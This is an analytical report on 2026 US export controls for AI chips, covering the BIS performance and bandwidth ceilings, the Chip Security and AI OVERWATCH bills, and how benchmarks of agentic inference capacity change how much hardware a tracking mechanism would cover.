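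### The two ceilings of January 2026

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) added memory bandwidth to the rules for finished chips on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials presumed they would refuse any licence to export controlled AI chips to China. Under the new policy, they judge an application on its merits if the chip has both a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is ordinary working memory, and the total includes both the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor and the cheaper graphics memory that some chips use.

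The table applies the two ceilings to five chips, using the manufacturers' figures for dense arithmetic. It includes Intel's Gaudi 3 because that chip's arithmetic is unusually fast relative to its memory.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth | Both ceilings | TPP ceiling alone | Bandwidth ceiling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case |
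| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 6.0 TB/s | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 29,360 | 3.7 TB/s | Refusal presumed | Refusal presumed | **Case by case** |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 TB/s | Refusal presumed | Refusal presumed | Refusal presumed |

The H100 is easy to misclassify because Nvidia's headline speed assumes sparsity. That speed gives a TPP of 31,664, which is twice the correct figure and well over the ceiling.

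Removing the ceiling on processing performance would change the status of only one chip in the table, the Gaudi 3. Removing the bandwidth ceiling would change none, so for now that ceiling is mainly a precaution against future designs. It would matter for a chip that combined the H100's processor with the B200's memory, which would have a processing performance score of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 8.0 TB/s.

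It is also a weaker precaution than it looks, because it only sorts licence applications. Exporters need to apply under this policy only if a chip is on the control list, which still covers chips based on their TPP and performance density. A new version of the H20 with twice the memory bandwidth would not be on the list. Nvidia would need a licence to export it only because of the letter the government sent the company in April 2025, which set a threshold at the H20's own bandwidth.

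### Supply, testing and the 50% cap

Meeting the ceilings does not guarantee a licence. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders for its advanced chips or take up factory capacity needed for American buyers. The buyer in China must have procedures to keep out military users, including those who would rent the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia or six other places.

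Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must check a sample of the chips. The laboratory must have the expertise to confirm TPP, DRAM bandwidth, the bandwidth of links to other chips, and the capacity of the memory packaged with the processor. BIS therefore collects four measurements relevant to a chip's usefulness and sets a ceiling on two of them.

The volume condition has its own denominator, which is the aggregate TPP of a product shipped to customers in the United States. The aggregate TPP of the same product exported to China and Macau can be at most 50% of that amount. Because every chip of a given product has the same TPP, the limit would allow the same number of chips if BIS had written it in memory bandwidth.

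That would change if exporters could pool their products. Suppose Nvidia had sold a million H100s in the United States and could count them towards its allowance for exporting H200s. It could then send 500,000 H200s to China, which is 50% of the American total by computing performance but 72% by memory bandwidth.

The policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials still presume they will refuse licences for shipments from a third country or to a Chinese company's data centre in, say, Malaysia. An H200 is therefore easier to license for a user in Beijing than for a Chinese-owned site abroad, which makes sense only if BIS thinks it can track direct sales better.

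### Which chips the Chip Security Act would reach

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would extend US control of chips beyond the export licence. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for covered chips sent to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

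The bill defines such mechanisms broadly. Inspectors could visit the buyer's data centre periodically, or an American cloud company could attest that it still controls all its chips. A trusted server at a known place could also verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than about 200 kilometres from the server. The bill rules out requiring a kill switch or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

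As introduced in May 2025, the bill identified the chips it covered by their control list numbers, mainly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. For processors, those entries use TPP and performance density but not memory, so the bill would require a mechanism on an H200 but not on an H20. Suppose a manufacturer exported 500,000 H200s and 500,000 H20s, and every H200 had a working mechanism. The mechanism would cover 100% of the chips in the legal definition, 87% of the exported arithmetic performance and 55% of the exported memory bandwidth.

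The June version also excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres, and every chip inside the United States. The second exclusion could lower global coverage more than any choice of weight. If, hypothetically, 70% of the world's AI compute were in the United States, the mechanism could reach at most 30% of the world's stock. This hardly matters for catching smugglers, where the relevant denominator is the chips that have gone abroad, but it matters a great deal for using the same mechanism to verify an international agreement that also binds American developers.

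A chip that meets the definition may still not be governed in practice. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, points out that periodic inspections need not be surprise inspections, so an owner who knows the date can move chips back beforehand. The Commerce Department could prevent this by choosing random inspections or location checks, but the version she examined does not require it to. Nvidia and other companies had earlier argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

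### Memory and link thresholds in the AI OVERWATCH Act

A companion bill takes a different approach to memory. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks and five colleagues introduced on 30 April, would require a licence to send a "covered" chip to China and several other countries, and would give Congress 30 days' notice before any approval. A chip is covered if it is on the control list or passes the arithmetic thresholds of 2023. It is also covered if it meets any one of these conditions:

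- **memory:** total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- **links:** bandwidth to other chips of 1,100 GB/s or more
- **both together:** a sum of 1,700 GB/s or more

These tests would bring a chip under the licence requirement however slow its arithmetic is. The H20's memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s is far above the threshold. Nvidia's L20, a weaker chip designed for China at the same time as the H20, has a bandwidth of 864 GB/s and would still fall outside the requirement. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has enough bandwidth, at 1,792 GB/s, but would also fall outside because the bill excludes products that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

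The bill's outright ban is narrower and applies to "restricted" chips. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. It is therefore below both the 21,000 TPP threshold and the density threshold, while the B200 is above them. For any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, the much lower arithmetic thresholds of 2023 apply instead. None of these tests involves memory, so the ban would not cover a future chip with very slow arithmetic and very fast memory, although that chip would need a licence.

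For totals, the bill goes back to measuring arithmetic performance. Before approving a licence, officials would have to certify that it does not harm the American lead in "total nationally installed processing power capacity". An American company that wants an exemption from some licensing rules could not place most of its aggregate TPP abroad, but it could place most of its memory bandwidth there. For example, a company with 100,000 B200s at home and 170,000 MI325Xs abroad would have 50.3% of its TPP in the United States but only 44% of its bandwidth.

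Congress has considered better measurements when the aim was to assess chips rather than restrict them. A proposed amendment to the same defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) called for assessing chips from Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese designers, by processing power, memory capacity and bandwidth, link bandwidth, energy efficiency and several other properties. An assessment can report each of these separately, whereas a legal threshold has to reduce them to a yes or a no.

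An earlier bill from Banks, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. According to congress.wiki's *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, it similarly covered chips based on either their place on the control list or numerical performance thresholds. Congress left the act out of the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

### Where the bills stand

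The two current bills are close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version was expected to include both, along with the MATCH Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment. Support grew in November after allegations of ties between Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as seeing a growing consensus for limits.

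On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to join the package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had already agreed and that the text was due within days. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill. At a Senate hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

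The final definitions could differ from the earlier ones. People familiar with the talks told Al-Eqtisadiah that negotiators had made only slight changes, but both news reports describe a ban on chips of the B200's generation for at least 18 months, which is not in the April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act. The reports also mention provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. If the earlier definitions survive, the law will contain two lists of covered chips, and the H20 will be on the list for licences but not the one for security mechanisms.

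The Commerce Department has begun to restrict remote access to chips by regulation. Al-Eqtisadiah describes a November 2026 rule as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters that could train advanced models. The test is again about training, although companies can also rent chips to serve users.

### Building just beneath both limits

Nvidia could design the H20 as it did because the rules did not limit memory. A threshold that covers both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth prevents designers from adding unlimited bandwidth to a chip with reduced arithmetic speed. This is an improvement for chips on the control list, but designers can still build chips just below both limits. The best chip that the January 2026 ceilings allow would have 1.3 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and 1.9 times its memory bandwidth.

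AMD's MI325X already reaches 99.6% of the TPP ceiling and 92% of the bandwidth ceiling. AMD launched the chip in 2024, so it did not design it to fit the rule. BIS seems to have fitted the rule to the products it had decided to allow, which it names in the text, rather than working out how much capability would be dangerous.

A new design could deliberately do the same. The B200 consists of two large dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. Half of one would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s, which is below both ceilings and slightly better than an H100 on both measures. The sales conditions would be a greater obstacle than the ceilings. Sales to China are limited to 50% of American sales, so a chip made only for China would have a limit of zero. The summary of the January rule also limits the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the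 rule, although the amended regulations do not repeat that cutoff date.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop the half-B200 more directly. At roughly 800 square millimetres, the die would have a performance density of about 22, above the limit of 21. The lower thresholds would also apply, because the chip would be first marketed after January 2026. A cut-off date treats a modest new chip more harshly than a powerful old one, but it prevents designers from tailoring new chips to the higher thresholds.

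The bill's limit on the sum of memory and link bandwidth is another way to meet the objection. Without it, a chip could have 1,399 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,099 GB/s of link bandwidth, or 2,498 GB/s in total. The limit cuts that total by almost a third. The January rule could have treated arithmetic and memory bandwidth similarly, for example by expressing each as a fraction of its ceiling and limiting the sum. The H200 scores 0.75 + 0.74 = 1.49 on this scale and the MI325X scores 1.92, so a limit of 1.6 would admit the first and exclude the second. Designers would still design chips just below the limit, but they would have to choose which kind of work to favour.

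Neither approach covers properties that the January rule doesn't limit, such as memory capacity, which determines how many users a chip can serve at once. On the assumptions that gave 61 users for an H100 (Llama 3 8B with 8,000 tokens of context each), an H200 has room for 119 and an MI325X for 228. A manufacturer could add memory capacity without affecting either score.

The definition of memory leaves another gap because it counts bandwidth to DRAM, while some inference chips hold the model in SRAM, a faster memory built into the processor. The first chip from the American company Groq has no external DRAM, so its total DRAM bandwidth under the rule is zero, even though it reads its SRAM at up to 80 TB/s, more than twelve times the ceiling. With a TPP of 6,000, it would qualify for case-by-case review. Each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so a large model needs hundreds of them, and using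 them is an expensive way around the limit.

Limits on a single chip also do not stop a buyer from adding more chips to serve more users. The 50% cap is the only part of the January rule that limits the total, and it grows with American sales. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send a million to China. Those would equal a million H100s in arithmetic throughput and about 1.4 million in memory bandwidth.

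## Measuring serving capacity directly: Epoch AI's 2026 index and the agent benchmarks

The January 2026 rule limits a chip's arithmetic and its memory bandwidth separately, but neither figure measures how many users the chip can serve. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published an index that expresses a chip's serving capacity as a single number. On this index Nvidia's GB300 is worth about 25 H100s, although its arithmetic and its memory are each only about two and a half times as fast. Older chips count for almost nothing on the index, though they keep much of their weight when chips are counted by memory.

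### What the index models

Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index on 9 November. The index compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s, because inference performance can improve much more than arithmetic speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Scores are in GB300-equivalents, so a chip that can handle half as much of the workload as a GB300 scores 0.5. An H100 scores about 0.04, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), which summarises Epoch's results.

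In this agentic workload, a model carries out a long task, such as repairing software, by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Most of what it has read stays in its context, so inputs can grow past 100,000 tokens while each output stays short.

The workload has to stay fixed because a server can generate more tokens in total by serving each user more slowly. Nexithon Technologies cites results that MLCommons, an industry consortium, published for Vera Rubin NVL72, the Nvidia system that follows the GB300. With five requests at once, the system generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests at once, it generated 48,929 tokens per second, 61 times as many, but only 32 per user, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

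Li's index is a model, so its scores are estimated rather than measured. Epoch AI's May 2026 article *Is a compute crunch coming?* shows how such an estimate works. It models Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on racks of 72 GB200s, the chip before the GB300. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. For a batch of *B* users, the arithmetic takes about 1.5 × *B* milliseconds and moving the data takes about 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds. A server can process one user's input (prefill) while generating another's output (decode), so the longer of these two times determines how long the batch takes. Data movement is the limit up to about 870 users, and arithmetic is the limit beyond that. With 25,000-token inputs, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users.

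Epoch then fitted this calculation to 111 measured runs of a closely related AI model. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The low bandwidth figure includes time the chips spent communicating with each other, which the May model did not treat separately.

The choice of workload had a larger effect than any of these corrections. Epoch estimated that the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs. With inputs 16 times as long (128,000 tokens), the estimate fell by a factor of 40, to 500 million tokens per second.

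### Two million new chips and five million old ones

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, called NVL72. Epoch lists a rack at 1,080 petaflop/s of 4-bit arithmetic, 20.7 TB of high-bandwidth memory and 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Each chip therefore has 15 petaflop/s, 288 GB and 8.0 TB/s.

Suppose a mechanism governs two million GB300s, while five million H100s remain ungoverned. The coverage share then depends on the weight as follows:

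| Weight | H100 | GB300 | GB300 relative to H100 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 29% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s | 2.4 | 49% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1,979 trillion/s | about 5,000 trillion/s | 2.5 | 50% |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6 | 59% |
| Modelled agentic capacity | 0.04 | 1 | 25 | 91% |

The last figure is (2 × 25) ÷ (2 × 25 + 5 × 1) = 50 ÷ 55. An official checking whether the mechanism reached most of the hardware that can run agents could reasonably ignore the H100s, but not when counting training compute, where they make up half the total.

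The index has the opposite effect when new chips escape governance. If smugglers diverted 100,000 GB300s, the loss would equal 250,000 H100s by arithmetic performance and 2.5 million by agentic capacity. A mechanism built into new chips looks better under this weight than under any other in the table, but each new chip it misses also counts as a larger loss.

### Linked groups and required speed

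According to Nexithon Technologies, in Epoch's model a GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server of eight. Both contain the same silicon, which Nvidia calls Blackwell Ultra. They differ in the number of chips that Nvidia's fast links join into one group.

A rough calculation shows why the size of the group matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 GB at 4 bits each. A server of eight H100s has only 640 GB, so the model needs two servers. That leaves 480 GB for users' KV caches, or 30 GB per chip. A rack of GB300s has 19.9 TB left after loading the same weights, or 277 GB per chip. Each GB300 therefore has about nine times as much memory left for KV caches as each H100, although its total memory is 3.6 times as large.

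Speed adds a second constraint. If each decode step produces one token per user, a service offering each user 60 tokens per second has 16.7 milliseconds per step. Reading the weights takes 14.9 milliseconds on the sixteen H100s and 1.4 on the rack. The next table shows how much cache each chip can both hold and read in the time left. The number of users is proportional to that amount.

| Required speed per user | H100, group of 16 | B300, group of 8 | GB300, group of 72 | GB300 relative to H100 |
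|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens/s | 30 GB | 188 GB | 277 GB | 9 |
| 40 tokens/s | 30 GB | 100 GB | 189 GB | 6 |
| 60 tokens/s | 6 GB | 33 GB | 122 GB | 21 |
| 180 tokens/s | None | None | 33 GB | No finite ratio |

The ratio dips at 40 tokens per second because an H100 can still read its whole memory in the time available for each token, while a GB300 no longer can. Above about 67 tokens per second, the H100s cannot finish reading the weights in that time, so they cannot serve any users at those speeds.

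This calculation leaves out the time spent on arithmetic and the delay in sending messages between chips. It also assumes that every step reads all the weights, but DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only some of its specialised sub-networks for each token, so a small batch would read less. Epoch estimates that speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, can triple decoding throughput at a given batch size, so the real cut-offs are higher than those in the table. An operator could also spread the model over more H100s, although the network between servers is much slower than the links inside a rack. The table shows how a chip can gain more in serving capacity than in any of its specifications, but for these reasons it doesn't predict Li's figure of 25.

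The H20 counts for less in the same way. Eight H20s have 768 GB of memory, just too little for this model, and sixteen leave 46 GB per chip for caches. At 20 tokens per second, a GB300 is then worth six H20s, compared with two by memory bandwidth. A million H20s would equal 500,000 GB300s by bandwidth but only about 170,000 by this measure, and their slow prefill would reduce that further.

No US threshold measures the size of a group of linked chips. The B300 and GB300 have the same memory and link bandwidth per chip, so a rule that applies to individual chips treats them almost identically. The 256-chip groups that BIS considered exempting in 2023 would have been more than three times the size of a GB300 rack.

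### AgentPerf: how many agents a chip can sustain

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, measures serving capacity by running a workload. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software. A session can last 200 turns and exceed 100,000 tokens. Inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average roughly 27,000. The test set is private so that vendors cannot tune their systems to it.

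The benchmark fixes a standard of service and searches for the largest number of agents that a system can sustain. The first results use DeepSeek V4 Pro and three tiers:

| Tier | Output speed | Wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tokens/s | 10 seconds or less |
| 2 | 60 tokens/s | 5 seconds or less |
| 3 | 180 tokens/s | 3 seconds or less |

Three-quarters of requests must reach the output speed, and 95% must meet the limit on waiting time. The test doubles the load until the system misses a target, then narrows the range until it finds the maximum load. Operators may use the methods they would use in production, including speculative decoding and separate chips for prefill and decode, as long as output quality does not fall.

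Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 concurrent agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41. Per megawatt, the figures are 61,400 and 2,600, a ratio of about 24. The second ratio is smaller because a GB300 uses more electricity. The figures imply about 940 watts per GB300 and 540 per H200. NVIDIA claims up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt in the fastest tier, and credits the 72-chip group for part of the lead.

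The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. If the five million ungoverned chips were H200s, coverage would still be 50% by arithmetic, but it would fall to 40% by memory bandwidth and 45% by memory capacity. AgentPerf's results would put coverage at 94%, with the H200s providing only 6% of serving capacity despite their better memory.

Part of the gap may come from uneven tuning. Nvidia supplied the configuration for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis built the H200's and warns that this configuration may have more room to improve. If better tuning tripled the H200's result and left the GB300's unchanged, the ratio would fall from 41 to 14 and coverage, the GB300s' share of capacity, would fall from 94% to 85%.

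### AgentX: longer contexts and more reuse

SemiAnalysis runs a second agent benchmark, AgentX, on a wider range of hardware. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) describe its launch in August on more than 1,000 chips, from the MI300X and H200 to the GB300. They argue that the older practice of testing with one fixed input length and one fixed output length misrepresents current use, because agents repeatedly return to the same context. More than 95% of the input in AgentX is text whose keys and values the system has already computed and can reuse.

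SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains how the test works. Volunteers let a program record the timing and length of every request in their sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SemiAnalysis then replaces the content with synthetic text that has the same length and the same repetitions. The dataset has 393 sessions, and 44% of them include subagents, which the main agent starts to work on parts of a task. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. After a warm-up that fills the caches, each configuration runs for an hour.

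If a system reuses 95% of a 142,000-token input, it processes only about 7,000 new tokens. But it must keep the rest in a cache, and a chip's own memory soon fills up. Operators can move caches to the server's ordinary memory or to flash storage and fetch them when the agent returns. AgentX allows operators to use ordinary memory but caps it at 3 TB for servers with no standard amount.

This storage can matter as much as a new generation of chips. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by WEKA, which sells storage, and Nebius, a cloud company. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro for 512 active sessions on one server with eight B300s. With shared flash storage, the server generated 3.7 times as many tokens per hour as with high-bandwidth memory alone. Without the storage, 60% of its prefill work was recomputing text it had already processed. Chip counts leave out flash drives, and none of the mechanisms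 proposed for chips would apply to them.

AgentX shows smaller gaps than AgentPerf when the chips are closer in age. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* compares the cost of serving DeepSeek V4 Pro at 50 tokens per second per user. Serving costs 10% more on the B300 than on the older B200, and 48% more on AMD's MI355X. A buyer who pays for output at this speed would therefore gain nothing from the newer Nvidia chip in an eight-chip server.

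### Software and number formats

Of these influences, software makes a stable weight hardest to set. In November, doubleAI used its optimisation system to rewrite the software that serves DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, on B200s. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. On the AgentX workload, its B200s were faster than every comparable published GB300 configuration. The threefold gain is larger than the 1.9-fold gain that Epoch's model attributes to the bigger linked group.

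Better software changes the coverage share only if it speeds up some chips more than others, because an equal speedup multiplies governed and total capacity by the same factor. In the example with five million H100s, software that tripled their output and did nothing for GB300s would cut agentic coverage from 91% to 77%. An owner who cannot buy new chips has a strong reason to improve the software for the old ones, so a weight based on public benchmarks could understate the capacity of ungoverned hardware.

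AMD's MI355X has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as Nvidia's B300, so a raw count of memory treats the two as equal. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* reports that the B300 generated 247 tokens per second per chip and the MI355X generated 91 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8,000-token inputs at 75 tokens per second per user. Artificial Analysis expects AMD's results to improve considerably as its software matures, so the MI355X's weight could rise without any change to the hardware.

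Even a count of arithmetic operations depends on the number format. The H100 can store weights in 4 bits, which saves memory, but it has to convert them to a longer format before multiplying them. A GB300 can multiply 4-bit numbers directly at 15 petaflop/s, 7.6 times the H100's best 8-bit speed. Counting each chip at its fastest format would raise coverage in the central example from 50% to 75%. Under the US score, TPP, a GB300 at 4 bits scores 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, which is 3.8 times the H100's score and makes coverage 60%.

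Faster 4-bit arithmetic helps mainly with prefill and very large batches, and only with models that still work well at 4 bits. A denominator based on arithmetic throughput therefore has to specify the number format, just as one based on serving capacity has to specify the serving speed.

The GB300 will probably also fall far behind newer chips when the required speed is high. NVIDIA ran AgentX on its new Vera Rubin racks and measured up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user. At that speed, a GB300 rack is close to the limit of what it can serve, as the H100s were at 60 tokens per second. The gap should be much smaller at slower speeds, so a Vera Rubin chip has no fixed value in GB300-equivalents.

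### How fast older chips lose weight

Nine days after introducing the index, Li combined it with chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to estimate how fast the world's serving capacity was growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that agentic capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. On average, each unit of 8-bit compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier.

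Epoch's May article had described a slower trend. It estimated that arithmetic was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year and memory bandwidth by 4.1, and concluded that serving capacity would follow arithmetic, the slower of the two. But its model covered only GB200s and GB300s, all in racks of 72, so it left out the gain from adding such racks to a stock of older chips in servers of eight. The shift to racks probably explains part of the difference between the two estimates, although they also cover different periods.

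With Li's rates in place of the invented ones in the earlier example, where every new chip carries a mechanism and no chip retires, the mechanisms would cover 62% of arithmetic capacity (1 − 1 ÷ 2.6) and 78% of agentic capacity (1 − 1 ÷ 4.6) after one year. After two years, they would cover 85% and 95%. If coverage is measured by agentic capacity, a government would have much less reason to retrofit chips that customers already own, which is harder than building mechanisms into new ones.

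That conclusion depends on agents continuing to need large models, long contexts and quick answers. An H100 has 42% of a GB300's memory bandwidth and 28% of its memory capacity. The 4% figure in Li's index combines those specifications with assumptions about the workload, and an H100's owner can run other workloads.

### Cheaper workloads

Most of the GB300's advantage disappears with small models. Llama 3 8B fits on a single chip, so the size of the linked group doesn't matter. With 8,000 tokens of context per user, a GB300 has enough memory for 259 users and generates about 7,200 tokens per second in total, compared with 61 users and about 2,550 tokens per second on an H100. The GB300's output is 2.8 times as high, which is not far from the ratio of the chips' memory bandwidths.

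Other evidence on small models supports the same conclusion. Nexithon Technologies reproduces planning figures from Amazon's cloud division that give an H100 only 3.5 times the throughput of an L4, a low-power Nvidia chip, at three times the cost. An H100 has about eight times the L4's 16-bit arithmetic speed and eleven times its memory bandwidth. The planning figures are rough and lack the detailed settings of a benchmark, but they suggest that even specifications can exaggerate the value of a powerful chip for light work.

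With short contexts and batches large enough that arithmetic speed is the limit, the GB300's advantage over the H100 is 2.5 times with 8-bit numbers, or up to 7.6 times if the model works well with 4-bit ones. In SemiAnalysis's results with 8,000-token inputs, the older B200 wrote 255 tokens per second per chip, slightly more than the B300, even though the B300 has about 50% more memory and 50% more 4-bit arithmetic capacity. The two chips ran different serving software, and the B300 led when the required speed rose from 75 to 100 tokens per second.

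Offline batches relax the remaining constraint, because nobody is waiting for an answer. An operator who labels millions of documents overnight can fill each chip's memory with caches and accept slow output for each document. By the earlier calculation, an H100 serving DeepSeek V4 Pro has 30 GB for caches and takes 24 milliseconds to read its full memory at each step. A GB300 has 277 GB and takes 36 milliseconds, so it writes about 6.1 times as many tokens per second. The GB300 still has an advantage on large models, but a much smaller one than when users need quick replies.

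For the same two million governed GB300s and five million ungoverned H100s, coverage would be:

| Work | GB300 relative to H100 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Short contexts, limited by 8-bit arithmetic | 2.5 | 50% |
| Small model with 8,000-token contexts | 2.8 | 53% |
| Large model, offline | 6.1 | 71% |
| Short contexts, limited by arithmetic in each chip's fastest format | 7.6 | 75% |
| Large model at 60 tokens/s per user | 21 | 89% |
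| Epoch's agentic workload | 25 | 91% |

Except for the last row, these ratios come from specifications and simplified formulas, so the exact percentages matter less than the spread. All six rows describe inference, so a report that a mechanism covers 90% of "inference-relevant" compute is incomplete unless it specifies the model, the context length and the speed users require.

Which rows matter most depends on what people use AI for. Quilici and colleagues say that agentic work with long contexts now dominates production traffic, which supports Li's choice of workload. But short requests remain a large business. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, and Epoch assumed in May that many of these came from brief search summaries. H100s can do that work well, and moving it onto them would free newer chips for agents. An old chip can therefore add to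 a company's agentic capacity without running any agents itself, and scoring each chip separately misses this effect.

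## Chips built for one phase of the work

Scoring each chip separately becomes even harder when two chips share the work of one request. Many providers now run prefill on one set of machines and decode on another, and chipmakers have begun to design chips for one phase or the other. Nvidia announced a prefill chip, the Rubin CPX, and produces a decode chip, the Groq 3 LPU. Google split the latest generation of its TPUs (tensor processing units, its own AI chips) into a training version and a serving version, and Huawei has divided its Ascend 950 line by phase. No single specification is a sensible measure of such chips. A Groq 3 LPU has the memory bandwidth of 45 H100s but less than a hundredth of the memory capacity of one.

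### Splitting a request between machines

When one chip does both phases, a long prefill can hold up every user who is waiting for the next token. *Callo* (2026), a paper on serving software, explains that disaggregated serving avoids this by giving each phase its own chips. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes how one provider does it. A prefill machine processes the input and builds the KV cache. A decode machine checks that it has room for the cache, which then moves to it over the network. The prefill machine then frees its memory, while the decode machine queues the request and generates the answer.

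Transferring the cache takes much less time than building it. For Llama 3 70B, the cache for 8,000 tokens is 2.6 GB, which takes about 52 milliseconds to send over a 50 GB/s network link. Building it takes an H100 at least 1.1 seconds of computation.

Separating the phases lets the operator size each pool independently, which *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) gives as a reason the industry adopted the method. The operator can also use different chips for each phase. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) found that prefill of inputs of about 4,000 tokens left 97% of the memory bandwidth idle on an A100, the general-purpose chip that preceded the H100. Chips with GDDR, the cheaper memory found in gaming cards, were competitive at prefill for roughly a tenth of the price per chip. Huawei Cloud runs prefill on its older Ascend 910B chips and decode on the newer 910C.

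### What a chip is worth beside another

The H100 and the H20 show how much the pairing matters. Suppose every request to Llama 3 8B has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At peak speeds and with full memory, the roofline model gives these rates in requests per second:

| | Prefill only | Decode only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| H20 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.85 |

An H100 and an H20 working separately would handle a total of 2.8 requests per second. If the operator links them, the H20 can decode all the time, while the H100 does all the prefill and spends the remaining 44% of its time decoding. Together they handle 4.3 requests per second. An H20 has 0.44 times the capacity of an H100 when it works alone, but linking it to an H100 adds the capacity of 1.24 H100s.

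The general rule is that the scarcer phase sets the limit:

**Requests per second = the smaller of (total prefill capacity) and (total decode capacity)**

Adding up chip scores ignores this rule. The next table applies four ways of counting to a small fleet and a larger one, with every result in H100s:

| Way of counting | 100 H100s and 100 H20s | 100 H100s and 1,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 115 | 250 |
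| Each chip's output on its own | 144 | 541 |
| Memory bandwidth | 219 | 1,294 |
| Output of the linked fleet | **224** | **736** |

All three sums undercount the small fleet. In the larger fleet, prefill capacity is scarce, so the H20s have to spend more than half their time on prefill, which they do badly. Summing memory bandwidth then overcounts the fleet by 76%.

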